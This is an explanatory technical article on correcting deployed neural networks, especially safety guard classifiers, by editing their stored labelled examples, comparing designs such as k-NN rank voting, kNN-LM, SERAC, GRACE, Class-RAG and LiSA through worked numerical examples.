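# Correcting a deployed neural network by changing its stored examples

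## How a network can take its answers from stored examples

Most neural networks make predictions from their weights alone, which are the numbers adjusted during training. Some networks also search a memory of labelled examples each time they make a prediction about a new input. The people who run such a system can change its behaviour without changing its weights by making an edit, which means adding, relabelling or deleting an example. Researchers have built these systems to recognise images, tell individual animals apart and find grammatical errors. For AI safety, the interesting case is the guard, a classifier that checks another model's inputs or outputs for harmful content. Guards need correcting often because people keep finding new ways to word harmful requests.

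### Why an ordinary network is hard to correct

Suppose an image classifier mistakes a recent model of phone for a calculator. During training, a program ran batches of labelled images through the network and adjusted the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the error. What the network learned about phones is spread across many weights that also affect its predictions about calculators and remote controls, so there is no entry for "phone" that somebody could correct.

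The usual remedy is fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the mistake. *Labeled Memory Networks for Online Model Adaptation* (Shankar and Sarawagi, 2018) describes training as an infrequent batch job that needs a lot of computation, labelled data and manual tuning. It also reports that repeated updates on new examples tend to destroy useful things the network learned earlier, a problem close to what the field calls catastrophic forgetting.

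Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind put the complaint more strongly in *Towards flexible perception with visual memory*. They compared training to carving knowledge into stone and called later editing "nearly impossible". In the conference version, Geirhos and colleagues (2025) changed this to "hard", which is more accurate because developers routinely correct errors by fine-tuning. But each correction requires a training run, and nobody can tell by inspecting the new weights which other predictions have changed.

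### An older way to classify

Taking answers from stored examples predates deep learning by decades. Wilson (1972) traced the approach to work by Fix and Hodges in 1952, and was already studying the effects of editing the stored samples. The simplest version keeps a set of labelled points and gives each new point the label of the closest one.

Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*, proved the best-known result about this rule. With two possible labels, as the number of stored examples grows without limit, the rule's error rate approaches a value no higher than 2R*(1 − R*), where R* is the lowest error rate any rule could reach. The limiting error rate is therefore at most double the lowest possible. For example, if inputs of a certain kind are unsafe 90% of the time and nothing distinguishes the unsafe ones from the safe ones, the best possible rule always answers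 "unsafe" and errs on 10% of them. With an enormous memory, the closest stored example is almost identical to the new input, so its label is effectively a second draw from the same 90:10 odds. The nearest-neighbour rule errs when the two draws disagree, which happens 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. Cover (1982), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, described the result as meaning that half the classification information in an infinite sample lies in the nearest neighbour. Because the theorem covers only the infinite case, it gives no guarantee for a memory of ten thousand prompts.

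Aha, Kibler and Albert (1991), in *Instance-Based Learning Algorithms*, turned the rule into a general framework with three parts. A similarity function compares the new input with the stored examples, a classification function turns those similarities into a label, and an updater decides which examples to keep. Most learning algorithms do most of their computation when the training examples arrive, reducing them to rules or weights, and then need little computation to predict. Instance-based learning does little when an example arrives and most of its computation at prediction time, when it compares the new input with every example it has kept. Editing the stored examples therefore takes little computation, because there is no summary of them to rebuild.

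Of the framework's known weaknesses, the most important here was its dependence on the similarity function, which in 1991 compared raw attributes. Wilson and Martinez, in *Improved Heterogeneous Distance Functions*, give the standard example: an attribute that runs from 1 to 1,000 will usually outweigh one that runs from 1 to 10, unless someone rescales them. Rescaling doesn't always help. Aha and colleagues mention the concept of an even number, which their simplest algorithm can't learn if the only attribute is the number's value, because the closest neighbours of 8, for example, are 7 and 9. Photographs and sentences have the same problem, but more severely. Shifting a photograph by a few pixels changes nearly every raw value but leaves the subject the same.

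### Encoder, embedding and index

Deep learning provided a similarity function that works for photographs and sentences. An encoder is a trained network that turns an input into a list of numbers called an embedding. The closer two embeddings are, the more similar their inputs are by the encoder's measure.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. To compute it, the system scales each embedding to length 1, multiplies two of them number by number, and adds up the products. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. If the new input, called the query, has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), a stored example at (0.8, 0.6) has similarity 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 to it, and another at (1, 0) has similarity 0.6. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity, so the two examples lie at distances 0.04 and 0.4, and the first is the nearer neighbour. Some systems use ordinary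 straight-line distance instead, which ranks the examples in the same order when all embeddings have length 1.

Accuracy depends heavily on the encoder, because correct labels are of little use if the search retrieves the wrong neighbours. In *Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Baradad and colleagues (2025) tested several encoders with a memory of real images on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. An encoder with random weights got 1.84% of the answers right. One trained only on abstract shapes and textures drawn by short programs got 37.88%, one trained on photographs of places got 47.30%, and one trained on ImageNet itself got 68.89%. The researchers also point out that the encoder's weights still hold whatever it absorbed from its training data, and editing the memory doesn't change those weights.

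Even strong encoders miss some similarities. Kabra, Ovsjanikov and colleagues (2026) found in *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* that DINOv2, a widely used image encoder, gave a photograph and a depth map of the same scene embeddings about as similar as those of two photographs of unrelated scenes. When they searched one collection of indoor scenes for a picture of the same scene in another format, the nearest neighbour was correct only 4.6% of the time. Retraining the weights in the encoder's upper layers raised this to 46.1%, an improvement that editing labels alone could not have achieved.

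The last component is the index, the data structure used to find the stored embeddings closest to the query. For a small memory, it can be a table that the system compares with the query row by row. Large memories need a faster method, which software libraries such as Faiss provide. *DS@GT AnimalCLEF* (2025), an entry in a contest to recognise individual animals from photographs, used Faiss to fetch the closest stored images and returned the most common identity among them. If the nearest image was beyond a set distance, the system reported an animal it had not seen before.

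*Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels* (Schmaltz, 2019) proposed letting users change the stored examples of a network that flags grammatical errors. Its method, "exemplar auditing", stores a vector for every word in the training sentences, together with the network's prediction for that word and any labels the sentence has. When the network flags a word in a new text, the system looks up the nearest stored word and keeps the flag only if the network had flagged that word too. Schmaltz then added 50,000 correct sentences from news text to the database, without training the network on them, to reduce false alarms on news writing. Users could do the same after the model was deployed. Under this rule, a stored example can cancel a flag but can't raise one. The same rule would help a guard with harmless prompts it wrongly blocks, but not with harmful ones it lets through.

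### Google DeepMind's visual memory

The visual memory that Geirhos and colleagues built goes further, because the stored examples determine the whole answer. It is also about as simple as such a system can be, so it is a good case to study.

Building the memory takes one pass over a labelled dataset. The researchers froze the weights of an existing encoder, either DINOv2 or CLIP (which learned from images paired with text). They ran each of the roughly 1.28 million ImageNet training images through it and stored the resulting embedding with the image's label. Prediction needs only the embeddings and labels, so the memory doesn't include the images. Anyone who wants to inspect a suspicious example later will have to keep the original input too.

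To classify a query, the system computes its embedding with the same encoder and finds the k stored embeddings at the smallest cosine distance. It gives each of these neighbours a weight, adds up the weights for each label, and returns the label with the highest total. This is called k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) voting. At ImageNet's size, the researchers kept the memory as one matrix, with a row per image, and multiplied it by the query's embedding to get every similarity at once. For larger memories they used ScaNN, a search library, and went as far as a billion images with machine-generated labels. Accuracy was still rising at that size, with no training at any point.

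A larger memory can partly make up for a smaller encoder. The smallest DINOv2 model tested, which has 21 million weights, performed about as well with all 1.28 million examples stored as the 300-million-weight model did with roughly 70,000. With only one stored example per class, the large model classified 59% of ImageNet's test images correctly.

### Four ways to count the votes

The neighbours often disagree, so the system needs a rule for weighing their labels. Geirhos and colleagues compared four rules, all with the large DINOv2 encoder. The nearest neighbour's label alone was correct for 81.1% of the test images.

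| Voting rule | Weight of neighbour i | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1 | 83.2% |
| Distance | exp(−dᵢ), where dᵢ is its cosine distance to the query | 83.3% |
| Softmax | exp(sᵢ/0.07), divided by the sum of the same expression over all k neighbours, where sᵢ is its cosine similarity | 83.6% |
| Rank | 1/(2 + rankᵢ) | 83.6% |

Distance voting hardly differs from plurality voting because its weights fall slowly with distance. For example, two neighbours at distances 0.1 and 0.3 get weights of 0.90 and 0.74, so the nearer one counts only about 1.2 times as much. In softmax voting, with a constant called the temperature set to 0.07, the nearer one counts about 17 times as much. The paper writes the softmax formula with distances, which taken literally would favour the farthest neighbours, so the table follows the standard form, which uses similarities. Softmax voting with this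 temperature is the usual way to report k-NN accuracy, and *Growing to See* (2026) still uses it. Geirhos and colleagues found that other temperatures did worse.

Rank voting, their own proposal, weights each neighbour by its rank in closeness, regardless of the actual distance. The nearest neighbour has rank 0 and weight 1/2, the next has weight 1/3, then 1/4, and so on. With 100 neighbours, the first five hold about a third of the total weight, compared with a twentieth under plurality voting.

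In the table, rank voting only ties with softmax, but its advantage appears when k changes. Under the three older rules, accuracy rises and then falls as more neighbours join the vote, which Geirhos and colleagues attribute to distant neighbours getting too much weight. Under rank voting, accuracy rises and then stays level. This stability matters more in deployment than on a benchmark. *Growing to See*, for instance, tests k at 10, 20, 100 and 200 and reports whichever scores best on the test images. An operator whose queries arrive without correct answers can't choose k that way, and is better off with a rule that loses less accuracy when k is poorly chosen.

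### What the memory costs in accuracy

A linear classifier, a single trained layer on top of the same frozen encoder, reaches 86.3% accuracy on ImageNet, against 83.6% for rank voting. Rank voting therefore makes about 1,350 more mistakes on the 50,000 test images, but it gives the network a final step that people can edit without retraining.

Geirhos and colleagues also found a way to more than close the gap. They gave the 50 nearest neighbours, with their labels, to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general model that handles both images and text, and asked it to name the class of the query image. Accuracy rose to 88.5%. Gemini managed only 69.6% when it saw the query image alone, so most of the success came from the neighbours. The catch is that the last step now runs through the weights of another large network. With rank voting, anybody can work out on paper what an edit will do to a given query.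 With Gemini as the judge they have to run it and see. (There are other ways to combine a memory with a network, and the next section takes them up.)

These percentages can't be assumed to hold for guards. With ImageNet, the memory holds nearly 1,300 examples of every class, and the test images resemble the stored ones. A guard facing a new style of attack may have three examples of it, or none. The search and voting still work the same way with a text encoder and stored prompts labelled safe or unsafe.

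### A guard that lets a harmful prompt through

The sections that follow return to one small invented case. A company runs a chatbot behind a guard. For every prompt the guard fetches the k = 5 nearest stored prompts and applies rank voting. A user sends a harmful prompt, and the search returns these neighbours:

| Rank | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | safe | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| 1 | unsafe | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 |
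| 2 | safe | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 3 | safe | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| 4 | unsafe | 1/6 ≈ 0.17 |

"Safe" scores 0.50 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.95 and "unsafe" scores 0.33 + 0.17 = 0.50. The prompt passes.

Ranks start at 0 here. The formula in the visual memory paper is slightly ambiguous because its notation numbers the neighbours from 1, but Geirhos and colleagues say the added 2 prevents division by zero, which only makes sense if ranks start at 0. Starting at 1 would give 0.70 against 0.39 and the same wrong answer.

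The sixth-nearest stored prompt, at rank 5, is also safe. It has no vote now, but if somebody deletes one of the five nearest prompts, it moves up and gets one.

Changing k won't make this guard block the prompt, because "safe" wins at every value from 1 to 6. The two unsafe neighbours together weigh as much as the nearest safe one, and the other safe votes widen the margin. To block this prompt without retraining the encoder or replacing the voting rule, the company has to change the examples. It can't tell from the scores which change is right. The nearest prompt may be harmful but labelled safe by mistake, or all five labels may be correct and the memory may hold too few examples of this kind of attack.

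## Choosing how stored examples affect the output

Under k-NN voting, the labels of the stored examples nearest a query fully determine its prediction. Many developers want to give a memory less control, because they already have a trained model that gets most queries right and want stored examples to change only its mistakes. Researchers have designed several ways to attach a memory to such a model, and these differ in which mistakes an edit can correct. With some of them, the guard in the earlier example could still let the harmful prompt through even if every example in the company's memory were labelled correctly.

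### Mixing the memory's prediction with the model's

The simplest compromise is an average. In *Generalization through Memorization*, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) added a memory to a language model, a network that predicts the next word of a text, and called the result a k-nearest-neighbour language model, or kNN-LM. To build the memory, they ran the trained model once over a large collection of text. At every position they stored an embedding of the words so far, labelled with the word that came next. The embedding was a list of 1,024 numbers taken from inside the model's final layer, so the model served as its own encoder.

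Predicting a word then takes four steps:

1. The model processes the text so far and produces an embedding, along with its own probability for every possible next word, p_model.
2. The system fetches the k stored examples nearest to that embedding. Khandelwal and colleagues used k = 1,024.
3. Each neighbour gets a weight of exp(−d), where d is its squared straight-line distance from the query. The system adds up the weights for each word and scales the totals so that they sum to 1. This gives p_kNN, which is zero for any word that none of the neighbours has as its label.
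4. The system mixes the two predictions: p = λ·p_kNN + (1 − λ)·p_model.

The number λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, sets the memory's share of the final prediction. Khandelwal and colleagues chose it by testing values on held-out text. When the memory held the Wikipedia articles the model was trained on, 0.25 worked best. When they attached a memory of books to a model trained on Wikipedia, 0.65 worked best, since the model's own predictions were worse on books. That memory cut the model's perplexity on books from 34.84 to 20.47 without changing its weights. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better.) A model trained on the books reached 11.89.

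One example from the paper shows how much λ can limit the memory's effect. In a passage about a touring rugby team of the 1880s, the word after "a significant impact on the" is "development". The model gave that word a probability of 0.124. The memory held a sentence about the same tour with almost the same wording, so the probability from the memory, p_kNN, was 0.998. With λ at 0.25, the combined probability is only 0.25 × 0.998 + 0.75 × 0.124 = 0.34, despite the close match. With λ at 0.65, it would be 0.69.

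The same arithmetic limits what edits to a guard can achieve. Suppose the company mixes its five-neighbour vote with a trained classifier, sets λ to 0.25 and blocks any prompt whose probability of being unsafe exceeds 0.5. The classifier gives the harmful prompt a probability of 0.20. The two unsafe neighbours hold 0.50 of the total weight of 1.45, so p_kNN is 0.34 and the mixed probability p is 0.24. Suppose the nearest stored prompt was mislabelled and its label is corrected to "unsafe". Under pure voting, this edit would be enough to block the harmful prompt, because "unsafe" now leads by 1.00 to 0.45. In the mixture, p_kNN doubles to 0.69 but p rises only to 0.32, so the prompt still passes. Even if all five neighbours were unsafe, p would be 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40, which is below the 0.5 threshold.

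An edit that changes p_kNN changes p by λ times as much. With λ at 0.25, neighbours that are all labelled "unsafe" can block a prompt only if the classifier's own probability is above 1/3, and neighbours that are all labelled "safe" can release one only if that probability is below 2/3. Outside the range from 1/3 to 2/3, no edit changes the decision. Once λ exceeds 0.5, a unanimous set of neighbours always determines the decision, but the neighbours then also outweigh the classifier on queries it was handling well. A single λ therefore works poorly for correcting confident mistakes, which are often the ones a company most wants to correct.

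He, Neubig and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021), in *Efficient Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, tried letting λ vary. They had found that mixing helped less often than the average scores suggested, lowering the probability of the correct word for 61% of the words in their validation text. So they trained a small network to choose λ for each position, and skipped the search wherever λ was lowest. Skipping half the searches nearly doubled the speed and left perplexity almost unchanged, at 16.67 against 16.65. But this method can prevent edits to the memory from taking effect, because the small network computes λ from the text so far, the language model's confidence and word counts from the training data, none of which changes when somebody adds an example. If the network has learned to skip the search for a certain kind of query, new examples of that kind do nothing until somebody retrains the network.

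Khandelwal and colleagues believed that the memory helped most with rare patterns such as names and facts, and gave several convincing examples. Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, across a whole test set chosen to contain many rare words. Mixing improved overall perplexity from 17.30 to 15.68. But for words that occurred fewer than about 100,000 times in the stored text, p_kNN was on average lower than the model's own probability, so mixing made those predictions worse, and changing k didn't help. Usually the rare word was missing from all 1,024 neighbours, which made its p_kNN zero. Its stored embeddings were far apart, with those of other words in between, and the compression that keeps a large index manageable distorted them more than the embeddings of common words.

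A guard has two labels, and both are common, so this result doesn't carry over directly, but the search could fail in the same way. A few stored examples of an unusual attack may lie among many harmless prompts, and the system will then mix in a confident but wrong "safe".

Speed and storage matter less for a guard than for a language model. He et al. measured a language model's memory of 103 million entries, which took up 200 GB and slowed the model from 3,847 words per second to 277 because the system searched at every word. A guard searches only once per prompt, usually among thousands of examples. For language models, *MLP Memory* (2025) trains a compact network to imitate the search results. This removes the storage and the delay, but it also leaves no entries to edit.

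More recent work on images uses a trained network to do the mixing. Kang, Iscen and colleagues (2025), in *Memory-Modular Classification*, used a frozen CLIP encoder and a memory of pictures and text gathered from the web. For each class, their system picks the stored pictures that best match the class's stored text and averages their embeddings into a "prototype". It makes a second prototype from the text in the same way. For a query image, the system fetches the nearest pictures and texts, and a small network blends their embeddings into the query's. The answer is the class whose prototypes are most similar to the result. Only the blending network needs training, and it has 6.3 million weights, compared with 151 million in the encoder.

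Because the prototypes come from the memory, developers can replace the memory with one for different classes without changing any weights. Kang and colleagues trained the blending network on four labelled images per ImageNet class, then tested it on ImageNet and ten other datasets, swapping the memory each time. Accuracy averaged 66.2%, compared with 59.5% for a k-NN classifier.

The design is much better at replacing a whole class than at correcting one example. The blending step uses the neighbours' embeddings and ignores their labels, so relabelling a picture affects the output only by changing the prototypes. If a prototype averages 16 pictures, a mislabelled one makes up a sixteenth of it. If the system left a picture out of the average, its label has no effect on the answer.

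### Letting stored examples veto a prediction

In exemplar auditing, Schmaltz's method for flagging grammatical errors, stored examples can remove the network's flags but not add any. The basic rule keeps a flag on a word only if the network also flags the nearest stored word. A stricter version also requires that the stored word come from a sentence that a person labelled as containing an error.

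Whether editing labels has any effect depends on which version of the rule the developer picks. The basic rule uses f(x*), the network's own prediction for the stored word. That prediction follows from the frozen weights, so correcting the stored label doesn't change it. The news sentences that Schmaltz added to the database made almost no difference until the rule also checked their labels.

A veto removes correct flags along with false ones. On essays by learners of English, the basic rule raised the share of flags that were correct from 47.7% to 56.4%. But the share of errors the system caught fell from 36.7% to 26.9%, so the rule cancelled about a quarter of the correct flags. If the nearest stored sentence contains an error but somebody labelled it correct, fixing that label restores the flags it was blocking under the stricter rule, provided the network also flags the stored word. No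 edit would block the company's harmful prompt, because the classifier never flagged it.

Schmaltz noticed that when the network was wrong, the nearest stored word tended to be farther away. That suggested using the memory to judge how much to trust a prediction, which his recent work does. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification* (Schmaltz, 2025) explains that a weighted vote of a network's training examples can approximate its predictions, and that the network is often unreliable where the two disagree.

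The method calculates three quantities for each query:

- **Similarity, q.** Go through the stored examples from nearest to farthest. Count those that have the same label as the query's prediction and that the network itself classifies correctly, and stop at the first one that fails.
- **Distance, d.** Take a set of held-out examples with known labels, and find the share whose nearest stored example is farther away than the query's is. Do this for each label separately and keep the smallest share. A query in familiar territory gets a d near 1, and one farther out than anything in the held-out set gets 0.
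- **Magnitude, z.** This is the network's ordinary score for each label.

*Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (Schmaltz, 2025) combines them so that the confidence in label i is (2 + q)^(d·zᵢ), divided by the sum of the same expression over all labels. Suppose a guard scores a prompt 2 for "safe" and 0 for "unsafe". With q = 8 and d = 1, its confidence in "safe" is 10² / (10² + 1) = 0.99. Halving d lowers it to 0.91. With q = 0 and d = 1, the confidence is 4/5 = 0.80, and with d = 0 it is 0.50 for any q. Ordinary softmax would give 0.88 in all these cases, because it uses only the scores.

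As long as d is above 0, the label with the highest score stays on top whatever q is, so stored examples can't turn "safe" into "unsafe", but they can make the system decline to answer. Suppose the company stores its harmful prompt with the correct label. The network still classifies that prompt as safe, so it counts as a stored mistake, and q drops to 0 for every query whose nearest neighbour is that prompt. If the company accepts predictions only at a confidence of 0.95, the example's 0.80 is too low, and a person can review the prompt. Under a stricter rule that Schmaltz recommends, the system rejects every query with q = 0, however high its score. This is a deduction from the formulas, because Schmaltz kept the stored examples fixed in his experiments. Anyone who edits the stored examples should also recalculate the acceptance thresholds, which depend on q.

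The strict rule can leave most inputs unanswered when they differ from the stored examples. With the language model Phi-3.5 and a memory of film reviews, it accepted about 68% of new film reviews and got 99% of those right. It accepted fewer than 2% of social media posts, which were unlike anything stored, and got all of those right. Accepting the model's own confident answers instead covered 96% of the posts, but only 78% of those answers were right. The strict rule is more trustworthy, but it leaves more than 98% of the posts to be handled some other way.

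### Overriding the model within an edit's scope

To catch a harmful prompt that the classifier confidently labels safe, a stored example has to replace the classifier's answer. The system then needs a way to determine the edit's scope, meaning the queries whose answers should change.

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, trained a separate network for this. Their system, SERAC, leaves the original model alone and adds a memory and two smaller networks. The first is a scope classifier, g. The second, h, is a "counterfactual model", which answers a query on the assumption that a given stored example is true. A query x goes through these steps:

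1. For each stored example zᵢ, the scope classifier estimates the probability g(zᵢ, x) that x falls within its scope.
2. The system picks the stored example with the highest probability, z*, and calls that probability β.
3. If β is below 0.5, the original model answers as though there were no memory: f(x) = f_base(x).
4. If β is 0.5 or more, the second network answers from the query and that one stored example: f(x) = h(z*, x).

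In the paper's running example, from 2022, the stored question is "Who is the UK PM?" and the stored answer is "Boris Johnson". A rewording of the question is in scope, and so is "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?", although its answer is different. A voting system would find the right neighbour for that question but return the wrong label, so the second network is useful here. "Where did Boris Johnson go to university?" shares most of its words with the stored example but is out of scope. Mitchell and colleagues trained the scope classifier on hard cases like these.

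They built two kinds of scope classifier. One processes the query and a stored example together, which is more accurate in principle but requires running a network once for every stored example. The other, which they mostly used, embeds the query and the example separately and sets g to exp(−distance²), where distance is measured between the two embeddings. β then reaches 0.5 at a distance of about 0.83. Each stored example therefore controls a sphere of the same size, and training shapes the embedding space so that in-scope queries fall inside it.

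SERAC can correct mistakes in either direction, however confident the original model was, because it discards that model's answer. The remaining errors come from the two added networks. The scope classifier may miss a paraphrase or match an unrelated query, and the second network may misapply a correctly retrieved example. The company can store more examples, but it can't repair either network by editing the memory. The second network also receives only one stored example at a time, which reduces interference between edits but rules out any answer that depends on two of them.

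Both added networks need training before deployment on a collection of sample edits, each with queries inside and outside its scope. Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) object in *Aging with GRACE* that developers rarely have such a collection in advance. Their system, GRACE, needs only the errors that turn up in use.

GRACE works inside the original network. A network computes in layers, and each layer turns the list of numbers it receives, called an activation, into a new list for the next layer. The developer chooses one layer and attaches a memory to it. Each entry in the memory has a key, which is the activation that entered the layer when the network made an error, and a value, which is a substitute for the layer's output. It also has a radius and the correct label. When a query reaches the layer, the system finds the key nearest to the query's activation. If the activation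 lies within that key's radius, the value replaces the layer's output and is passed to the later layers. Otherwise, the layer works normally.

To make the value for each new entry, the system starts with random numbers and adjusts them over 100 steps of gradient descent, the procedure that ordinary training uses on weights. The later layers should turn the resulting value into the correct label. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout.

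When a new error arrives, the system has three options. Suppose the starting radius is 1 and the memory has one key, also with a radius of 1.

- If the new error is 3 away, the system adds a key with its own value and a radius of 1.
- If it is 1.5 away, the two spheres would overlap. When both errors have the same correct label, the system enlarges the old key's radius to 1.5 so that it covers the new error, and adds nothing.
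- If it is 1.5 away and the labels differ, the system adds a new key and gives both keys a radius of 0.75, half the distance between them.

The GRACE paper gives two versions of the radius test. In the prose, a query must lie within the radius of its nearest key, while in the formula it can lie within the radius of any key. The results differ when a wide sphere overlaps a narrow one. For example, if a query is 1 away from a key of radius 0.5 and 2 away from a key of radius 3, GRACE would leave it to the original layer under the prose version but apply the nearest key's value under the formula.

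Like SERAC, GRACE can correct confident mistakes in either direction, and it leaves the network's output unchanged outside the spheres. Whether a correction applies depends only on whether the query falls within a sphere's radius. GRACE can therefore leave the wrong answer in place for a paraphrase just outside the radius and apply the correction to a query inside it that didn't need one.

Relabelling a stored example is harder in GRACE than in a voting system, because GRACE uses the stored labels only while making edits, not when it predicts. Changing "safe" to "unsafe" in the memory therefore doesn't change the predictions unless someone also trains a new value. Deleting an entry is easier, because the model goes back to using the original layer's output for any input outside the other entries' spheres.

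### Putting stored examples in a prompt

Language models can also use stored examples as plain text in the prompt. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) used this method at Meta to build *Class-RAG*, a guard that checks the prompts people send to image generators. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the common practice of fetching relevant text and putting it in a language model's prompt.

Each entry in Class-RAG's memory has a prompt, a label, an embedding and a short explanation of the label, generated by the large language model Llama-3-70B. The memory has a safe part and an unsafe part, with about 3,500 entries each. When a query arrives, an encoder computes its embedding and Faiss finds the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones. The system puts these four examples, their explanations and the query into a prompt for a smaller model, Llama-3-8B, which Chen and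 colleagues had fine-tuned to classify queries using four such examples. The model outputs one word, and Class-RAG uses the probability of the word "unsafe" as its score.

Because Class-RAG retrieves two safe and two unsafe examples, the number of nearby examples with each label no longer matters. In the company's case, the five nearest prompts were safe, unsafe, safe, safe and unsafe. Class-RAG would retrieve the first and third as its safe examples and the second and fifth as its unsafe ones, which removes the safe majority that decided the vote. If somebody relabels the nearest prompt as unsafe, the unsafe examples become the first and second, and the safe ones become the third and fourth. The relabeled prompt's explanation also needs rewriting, or the classifier will receive an "unsafe" example with an argument for why it is safe. An added example can affect the output only if it is among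 the two nearest with its label.

As with Gemini and the visual memory, the only way to learn what an edit does is to run the classifier. Chen and colleagues switched every label in the memory, removed the explanations and ran the test prompts again. The classifier's answer changed from "safe" to "unsafe" for 99.49% of the safe prompts, but from "unsafe" to "safe" for only 12.29% of the unsafe ones. The researchers attribute the difference to Llama 3's safety training, which taught it to recognise much unsafe content by itself. Switching every label is much more drastic than correcting one, so these percentages don't show how much effect a single edit would have. They do suggest that edits would work well for making Class-RAG stricter and poorly for stopping it from blocking harmless prompts, whereas a veto is better at the latter.

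Fetching more examples for each query helps, but the gains shrink. Chen and colleagues scored the guard by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every unsafe prompt ranks above every safe one. On I2P++, a set of prompts unlike the guard's training data, the score averaged over plain and disguised prompts was 0.303 with no examples, 0.677 with four, 0.715 with six and 0.721 with eight. Each extra example lengthens the prompt and adds computation to every query, whereas a larger memory mainly requires more storage.

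The operator can see which four examples went into the prompt, but not how much each one affected the decision. During fine-tuning, the classifier learned to follow its answer with a citation of the examples it had used and an explanation. In operation, the guard stops after the first word to save time, so it never produces either. Even if it did, the explanation would come after the answer and might not describe how the model had reached it.

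*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer guard that puts rules in the prompt instead of the examples themselves. The guard is designed for AI agents that handle private data, where the right decision often depends on an organisation's own habits. Users report some of the guard's mistakes, and from time to time a language model turns the new reports into general rules in plain English, such as one that lets even people in confidential jobs share public information. For each query, the system retrieves the relevant rules and puts them in the prompt of the model that decides. If there are none to use, the original guard decides alone.

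A rule drawn from one report could easily be wrong, so LiSA counts how many later reports support it (s) and contradict it (c). It models the rule's true accuracy with a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution and uses a low percentile of that distribution as the rule's confidence. If no reports contradict the rule, its confidence is δ^(1/(1+s)), where δ is the chosen percentile. For example, with δ = 0.1, the confidence is 0.32 after one supporting report and 0.72 after six. If the operator set the threshold at 0.7, the first five reports would have no effect through this rule. Operators can set different thresholds for rules that refuse and rules that allow.

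When similar reports have conflicting labels, a general rule would be wrong about some of them, so the system writes narrower rules for each side and shows them with their counts, without any confidence threshold. In one such pair, about revealing that a friend had attended a public lecture, the label depended on whether the lecture was an ordinary talk or a fringe event. Kim and colleagues found that LiSA kept its advantage when a fifth of the reports had the wrong label. The drawback is that an urgent correction may have to wait for the next rebuild of the rules, and then for more reports that support it.

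### Comparing the designs

The more strongly a stored example affects the output, the more damage it does when it is wrong. In SERAC, one mislabelled example changes the answer to every input the scope classifier assigns to it. In LiSA, a single report may have no effect, whether it is right or wrong. The better choice depends on who writes the examples. A company whose trained staff check every entry can let each example have a strong effect, while one that takes corrections from the public would do better with a threshold for how much evidence a correction needs before it takes effect.

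The choice also depends on which errors need correcting. If harmful prompts are getting through, an override or Class-RAG will probably work better than a veto. A veto is safer for correcting blocks on harmless prompts, because it can only remove blocks. A company with both problems could combine the two approaches, for example by letting stored harmful prompts override its classifier at very short distances and letting stored harmless ones veto it.

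If the company has no trained classifier to preserve, plain voting is probably the best choice, because it is the only design here in which the stored labels and their weights account for the whole decision.

| Design | Training needed beforehand | Force of one edit | Running cost | Can people trace a decision to examples? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN voting | Encoder | Can flip a close vote | One search | Yes, with exact weights |
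| kNN-LM | Language model; somebody must also tune λ | Moves a probability by at most λ | A search at every word; 10 to 30 times slower in tests | Only the memory's share |
| Memory-modular classification | Encoder and a small blending network | Small for one picture, large for a whole class | One search in each memory and a small network | Partly, through class averages |
| Exemplar auditing | Classifier | Can cancel a flag or restore a cancelled one, but can't create one | One search per flagged word | Yes for a veto, no for the original flag |
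| Similarity-distance-magnitude activation | Classifier and an added layer | Can make the system decline to answer, but can't switch the label | One search through the stored examples | Yes for the confidence, no for the label |
| SERAC | Original model, scope classifier and second model | Replaces the answer throughout the estimated scope | A comparison with every stored example; the second model runs when one applies | To one example, which the second model then interprets |
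| GRACE | Original model only | Replaces a layer's output within a radius | A comparison with every key; 100 training steps per new value | To one past error, though nobody can read the value |
| Class-RAG | Encoder and a fine-tuned 8-billion-weight classifier | Probably strong towards "unsafe" and weak towards "safe" | One search in each half of the memory and a long prompt for a large model | To four examples, without their influence |
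| LiSA | Original guard and a general language model | Little until other reports agree, except where reports conflict | A search and a longer prompt; periodic rebuilding of the rules | To rules and their counts, without their influence |

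## Finding and relabelling the examples behind an error

To find out why its guard let a harmful prompt through, the company can read the five stored prompts that decided the k-NN vote. *Wrapper Boxes* (2023) calls such neighbours a faithful explanation, because the vote depends only on those examples. The company has to read all five, since the nearest two alone (one "safe", one "unsafe") wouldn't account for the result.

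Neighbours are weaker evidence of what caused an error in an ordinary network, which uses the examples only during training. In *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (2021), researchers removed the training examples nearest to a test image and retrained the network. Some predictions changed, but removing more neighbours didn't reliably change more of them. Rajani, Krause and colleagues found a clearer effect across a whole dataset in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations* (2020). They trained BERT, a widely used text encoder, on 1,666 pairs of sentences, then removed the 10% that appeared most often as neighbours and retrained it. Accuracy fell by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% when they removed a random 10%. Neighbours therefore matter on average, but a particular error may have another cause.

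### Four causes of an error

The first step is to check whether the answer was wrong. Geirhos and colleagues looked at mistakes their visual memory made on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers often get wrong. It labelled one photograph as a type of fence when the official label was "teddy bear". The neighbours it retrieved looked like the query image, and Geirhos and colleagues concluded that such errors raised doubts about the official labels. A complaint that a guard made an error can also be mistaken.

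Suppose the company's prompt really is harmful. It asks for a message that would trick a bank's customers into revealing their passwords, and presents this as a scene in a novel. A reviewer reads the five neighbours and their labels, and checks how far each one is from the prompt.

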